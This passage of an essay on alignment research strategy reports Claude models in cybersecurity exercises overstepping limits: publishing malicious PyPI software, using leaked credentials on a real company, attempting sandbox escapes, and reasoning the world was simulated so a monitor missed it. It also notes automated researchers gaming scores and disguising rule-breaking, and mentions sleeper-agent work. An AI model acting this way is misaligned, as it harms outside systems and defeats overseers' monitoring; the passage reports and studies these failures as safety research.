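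Both sides can find support in four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find secret information on a target machine. It had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

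In July, Anthropic called the incidents it then knew about closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

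Incrementalists can point out that both faults were already known in milder forms and that they respond to training. The researchers trained one version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for giving up. Its biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now calls that a mistake.

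The company also simulated parts of the incidents with other models. One test was a similar exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another measured how often models tried to break out of a sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
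| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sandbox escapes generally fell in newer models, with Mythos 5 as an exception. On harmful actions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that the results depend on details of the automated auditor and may not rank the models precisely. The newest models also did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake. Even so, the figures are weak evidence for steady improvement.

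The incidents also expose weaknesses in the evidence that developers rely on. Leike's case in January rested largely on automated audits, and Anthropic's pre-release audits of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The investigators found no single root cause. One of the company's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic also did not find the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

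None of this was a sharp left turn, and the company could investigate and change its training afterwards. Correction is supposed to work this way when people survive a failure and notice it, but neither is guaranteed with more capable systems. Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce.

### Using AI to do the remaining research

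Leike thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Carlsmith explains the reasoning in a 2025 essay. An aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts, so building an AI that can do this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also build the AI researcher first and then use its help. They might also succeed this way where they would have failed alone.

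The main obstacle Carlsmith examines is the difficulty of judging whether the AI's research is any good. Sometimes people have a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. In other cases they have to interpret experiments, as biologists do, and people have a fairly good record at that. But experiments and proofs can't settle some questions, such as whether an overall argument for a system's safety is sound. Carlsmith calls work on these questions conceptual research. People can only think and argue about it, and in fields like philosophy they go on disagreeing.

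He therefore wants to automate the checkable research first. Large numbers of AI researchers could then run experiments on how to check everything else. They could improve interpretability, look for signs that a model is scheming (deliberately seeking power while hiding its intentions), and test ways for AI to help people evaluate difficult arguments. Better tools would let people trust AI with more of the conceptual research.

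Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances. If it does, and people can't make those advances themselves, the plan becomes circular, because they would need the AI researcher's help to build it.

One commenter objected that even checkable research depends on conceptual judgement. They had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The shorter one probably measured how quickly the chemicals drift out of the gap between cells, which is a different process. People can usually check a mistake like this if an AI points it out, but they can't check an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith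 replied that other sciences face the same difficulty, so companies have a strong incentive to solve it, though he accepts that alignment includes more of the research that is hardest to check.

Soares shares Kosoy's worry that automation will favour capabilities research, and expects AI to help with it long before it can help with alignment.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan can fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. If the research finds no solution, people at least know they don't have one. A worse outcome is research that looks convincing but contains a systematic error that neither people nor AI systems notice, so developers go ahead with false confidence.

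A reader of Leike's post gave a reason to expect such errors. Human scientists tend to make different mistakes and correct each other, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a flaw. All ten will miss it about one time in a thousand if their judgements are independent, but half the time if their blind spots are identical.

### What automated researchers have achieved

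Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested what should be one of the easiest parts of this plan. They chose ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters.

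Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. This continued for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the benchmark questions.

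The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

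The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so the variety of tests mattered.

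For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Another of their experiments gives better evidence on whether the agents need human direction. In it, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

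They also tried a version closer to what Leike has in mind, in which one model helps align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet brought the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

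These results are good evidence that AI can reduce a failure once people know how to measure it, but they don't show whether anyone is making progress on the hard part of alignment. If Soares is right, the failure that matters most will appear only after a jump in capabilities, so nobody has a benchmark for it and the agents have nothing to optimize.

Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures among the main problems ahead. They also expect some failures to appear only during work that lasts days. Each trial would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

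Cheating could become a larger problem too. The researchers flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods (2.4%) as involving cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in some it had tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The researchers note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

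The Mythos 5 incident shows where automated research would fit into the cycle of correction. Anthropic had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has now added one, so automated researchers could start looking for better fixes. They might be able to fix a failure very soon after it is found, but somebody still has to find it, and in this case that happened after the model had attacked real systems.

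### Working forwards or backwards

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez of Anthropic describes two ways of choosing work. Back-chaining starts with a problem that needs solving and looks for an approach to it. Forward-chaining starts with a technique or result that looks promising, and the researcher works out its uses along the way. Perez uses both. A first experiment may take only a few hours, so a bad guess wastes little time. He finds forward-chaining especially useful when a new generation of models arrives, because there are many easy discoveries to make.

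He is more careful when researchers can't learn from an experiment what would be worth demonstrating. In its work on "sleeper agents", his team found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. Before the team settled on that project, one member spent a week thinking about which kinds of misbehaviour to try to create.

Perez acknowledges that many alignment researchers dislike forward-chaining. He thinks the disagreement is partly about whether the field is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. In his view, some fairly promising agendas get too little work, and a capable team could double the amount of good research on one of them. He says that people who don't find the existing agendas promising shouldn't follow this advice. Soares doesn't find them promising, and Wentworth feels the same about most empirical work.

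Automation may weaken Perez's reason for working forwards. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, while they paid their human participants $150 an hour. If AI can carry out well-defined projects that cheaply, human researchers will be more useful where nobody yet knows what to measure. In Chen and colleagues' study, people still chose the ten failures.

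## Whether a complete path can be recognized in advance

Anyone who chooses an agenda has to judge research that nobody has done yet. The criterion makes this especially hard because they must judge whether an unfinished path leads to a complete solution. Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this, and the limited evidence on how well people judge plans and proposals is discouraging.

### Planning with present knowledge

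Adam Jones spent several weeks looking for AI safety plans that covered the whole problem, including the hurdles that would remain once AI systems did what their operators intended. He found no clear, well-publicized plans, or even very plausible stories. Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician who writes on AI safety, replied in *Alignment is not all you need* (January 2025) that looking for such plans was a mistake.

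Vaintrob objects that a complete plan can only use what people understand when they write it. Researchers have little idea what very advanced AI will look like, how it will be misaligned, or what will make it hard to check. A detailed plan would focus on the parts of the problem they can already see and commit them to ideas that might soon be out of date. Vaintrob compares present knowledge to a map with many blanks, and he would rather fill in the blanks than plot a route through the finished parts. He therefore thinks research can be worth doing before anyone has a complete story of how it saves the world. But he considers some safety work too abstract to matter in any realistic future.

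The objection applies to some agendas more than others. A plan built around the way companies train today's chatbots could be obsolete within a few years. Kosoy's theory is meant to cover intelligent agents in general, so a new kind of AI is less likely to make it irrelevant. Her definitions could still turn out to be wrong.

Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon and runs workshops on planning, agreed with Vaintrob that real plans won't be end-to-end, but he thinks researchers should be able to explain how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts, and that most of them can't. His standard is the clear-role version of the criterion plus a requirement that the larger effort deal with the hard parts.

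Arnold plans his next round of work in detail and the rest of an agenda as concretely as he can, then pictures how the results would later help. He works backwards from the key problems and forwards through goals close enough to give him feedback. He expects surprises, but he thinks people who never picture how the pieces fit together will waste effort in predictable ways. Vaintrob replied that the two largely agreed. Their remaining difference arose from an exercise Arnold had run with a puzzle game, and was mostly about what to do when a problem allows only one attempt.

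### The "Baba Is You" exercise

In *Baba Is You*, players solve levels by pushing blocks around, including blocks with words that set the rules of the game. People normally learn how a level works by experimenting, but Arnold's instructions, published as *Exercise*, forbid any move until players have studied the screen, written down every step of a solution, and estimated how likely each step is to go as expected. If the plan fails, they write another. After three serious attempts, they can play normally.

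Arnold describes the results in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Each decided the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, put the chance that it was true at about 70%, and failed. Each then did the same with a second assumption and a third. All nine predictions were wrong, although one participant eventually lowered his estimate to 60%.

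If each prediction had an independent 70% chance of being right, nine failures in a row would happen about twice in 100,000 tries. But the predictions weren't independent, because one misunderstanding of a level could ruin all three of a person's attempts. Counting each person only once gives a probability of 0.3³, or about 2.7%. So these three people were probably overconfident about this game.

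A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given the plan suitably low odds. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance. That person expected surprises but kept being surprised by the kind of thing that went wrong, and ended up unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all.

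This is very weak evidence about alignment research. When Arnold published the instructions, he had tried the exercise on only about six people, including himself. They played different levels, he had no comparison group, and he did not know whether the skill would transfer to real problems. He also points out that a puzzle is easier than research in some ways, since it has a solution and the player finds out immediately whether a plan worked. It is harder in other ways, because designers deliberately make puzzles counterintuitive.

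The participants' reasoning is more useful than their scores. They reasoned from "my plan works only if this is true" to "this is probably true". Researchers could easily do the same with an agenda they consider the only hope, and a rule that favours agendas with a path to a solution gives them another reason to do so. Soares's test partly guards against this, because an agenda can pass it even if it has almost no chance of working.

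Arnold argues that people should get better at planning, because experiments can be slow or misleading and some things have to work the first time. He worries that newcomers to alignment choose interpretability or model testing because that work gives them feedback, whether or not it bears on superintelligence. He has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions, consider what they would do if those were false, and test their judgement on several kinds of problem. But he admits he has no result showing that his own training methods help.

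Vaintrob draws the opposite lesson, that people should avoid having to solve a complex problem in one attempt. He would give up on futures in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive step, because he thinks success in those futures is basically impossible without superhuman help. He also fears that people who believe they have found the perfect solution will sacrifice everything else to it.

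The exercise can't settle which of them is right, because Arnold didn't compare trained planners with untrained ones. Researchers also can't follow Vaintrob's advice by themselves, because whether humanity gets a second attempt depends on how suddenly AI improves and on what companies and governments do. Anyone trying to secure more attempts needs a plan for those factors too.

### Whether researchers can state the hard part

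Paul Christiano and John Wentworth argued about a related problem in the comments under Soares's 2022 post. Christiano recommended working on the hardest difficulties that researchers can describe concretely, even if none of them is the whole problem and more will turn up later. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition about the hard part that had barely been tested against reality or formal reasoning and was probably too imprecise to guide the choice of research.

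Christiano said that researchers at his organization, the Alignment Research Center, wrote down specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training. For example, it might carry out longer chains of logical deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after its developers had released it. The researchers then asked whether a proposed alignment method would keep working in each case, and added any failure to their list of problems. Christiano had considered several processes that could produce new abilities inside an AI without further training by its developers. Some raised real problems, but he saw none that ruled out his approach.

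Wentworth summarized this position, "uncharitably" by his own account, as assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not the hard part. If finding one is the hard part, researchers who work only on what they can already state will fail. He thought people usually notice similar obstacles in many approaches long before they can define them. He argued that they should then concentrate on describing the common obstacle and mostly ignore approaches that don't address it. He compared waiting for a precise statement to refusing any opinion on an updated Covid vaccine until a large clinical trial has finished.

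Christiano replied that a difficulty can be concrete without being formalized. He meant that a researcher can give examples of it and explain why it defeats particular approaches. They should also be able to say where in a plan it will appear, and change their mind if it doesn't. An AI that only pretends to be aligned is concrete in this sense, although nobody has a complete mathematical definition of it. Christiano agreed that a deeper problem might lie behind such examples, but thought that studying them was a good way to find it. He objected that Soares had not derived the sharp left turn from a series of failed plans, since existing plans fail for more basic reasons.

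Wentworth apparently replied that he basically accepted this. Elsewhere in the discussion, though, he argued that Christiano was ignoring useful evidence. Another commenter saw the opposite danger, that people following Wentworth's advice could spend unlimited time trying to define an obstacle that doesn't exist. Wentworth answered that they could discover the mistake either when they found no pattern among the failures or when they tried to formalize the pattern and it didn't hold.

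Christiano's method is better at rejecting a path than at approving one. A specific example of failure shows that a plan is incomplete, but a plan with no known failures may still fail in a way nobody has thought of. Wentworth's method might catch some of these failures earlier, but it would also reject good plans when his intuition is wrong.

Wentworth doesn't think researchers need to know the whole path. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build an electronic amplifier out of solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. Nobody knew how, and the first plans failed. He thinks this person should have worked on problems that blocked many different plans, such as how to build prototypes quickly and how to measure electric fields inside materials. People doing that work might have discovered the importance of very pure silicon, whichever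 plan they had started with.

His own plans changed similarly. He had intended to align AI directly with human values, and later came to think it was probably better to aim for an AI that accepts correction. His research on abstraction stayed much the same because both plans needed it. He says that Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had independently moved towards similar questions, which he takes as evidence that abstraction is a shared obstacle. This is some evidence, but researchers who read and talk to one another can also come to share a mistake.

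### The comparison with P versus NP

In July 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a *Call for suggestions* for a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. One reader asked him to cover the hard part of alignment. Another reader agreed that the hard part deserved emphasis, but used a famous problem in computer science to explain why people who care about it may not work on it directly.

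P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check whether everyone in a proposed group knows everyone else, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a group of a required size in a large network. Most experts think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

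A proof would have to rule out every possible fast method, however strange. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, gives an invented example that never searches for a group and only compares certain numbers calculated from the whole network. That method doesn't work, but a proof would also have to exclude every method like it.

Mathematicians have also proved that whole families of argument can't settle whether P equals NP. One natural approach is to simulate all the fast algorithms in turn and construct a problem that each of them gets wrong. Arguments of this kind would still work if every computer could consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of some fixed type. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so no argument that works with every oracle can settle the question.

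According to the commenter on Barak's post, this is why serious researchers often study something that looks only distantly related. For instance, they may try to prove that certain problems need large circuits, because they know they must settle some such question before P versus NP or together with it. The commenter thought alignment was in a similar state. Many people had tried to write a complete solution, found they couldn't, and turned to work they hoped would make at least some progress on the hard part.

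The analogy is a good argument against the strict version of the criterion. Researchers can understand the hard part well and still have good reasons to work on something without seeing how it would lead to a complete solution. Examples include Wentworth's work on abstraction and the simplified problems Kosoy solves before relaxing her assumptions.

But complexity theorists know exactly what they are trying to prove, and their barriers are theorems. Another commenter suggested teaching the barriers to alignment too, while warning that they would not be "nearly as crisp". One example was that no method can work if it requires first observing a fully superhuman AI. This follows if the first such AI has to be safe, but it doesn't rule out learning from slightly weaker systems, as incrementalists hope to do. Complexity theorists can also often prove how an indirect result relates to the main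 question, whereas alignment researchers usually have to rely on argument. The analogy therefore can't show whether a given piece of indirect work will help solve the main problem.

Researchers can have good reasons to work on a problem indirectly and still not find a path to a solution. *Respect the P v NP Problem* says that research on circuits and several related subjects has stalled far short of solving the problem, and that nobody has a viable approach. Alignment researchers may have a deadline, so they may not be able to wait for an approach to emerge as mathematicians can.

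### How well experts and AI judge proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could predict which safety research proposals experts would prefer, and measured how often the experts agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to 45 research questions. They were for short experimental projects, much narrower than whole agendas. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

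Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for preferences held with strong confidence. For a clearer test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these.

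In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI would behave, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. People who argue about whole agendas disagree about the same things, with much less evidence. However, the proposals all came from one AI model and may have been unusually similar in quality, so experts might find it easier to tell a good agenda from a bad one.

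The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the strongest models on general tests of practical work. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On pairs of the second kind, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had been instructed not to focus on this.

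The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving the answers that became the standard, while each model worked alone. After a reader pointed this out, one of the researchers behind the study agreed that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of people after a discussion. The people also had little time to think, since the schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

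A more basic limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which ones helped. If Soares is right that most of the field avoids the hard part, a model that agreed with the field would score well and still choose the wrong research. A score below chance could come from a model that recognized the field's mistake or from one with poor judgement.

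*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different standard but has a similar limitation. It gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models often chose similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that most of those ideas were weak, but experts might also give a low rating to a correct idea that their field had overlooked.

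A better test would compare judgements with results. That is possible for the automated researchers described earlier, because a program scored each of their methods soon after training. Nobody can similarly score a prediction that an agenda leads to a complete solution, because no agenda has produced one.
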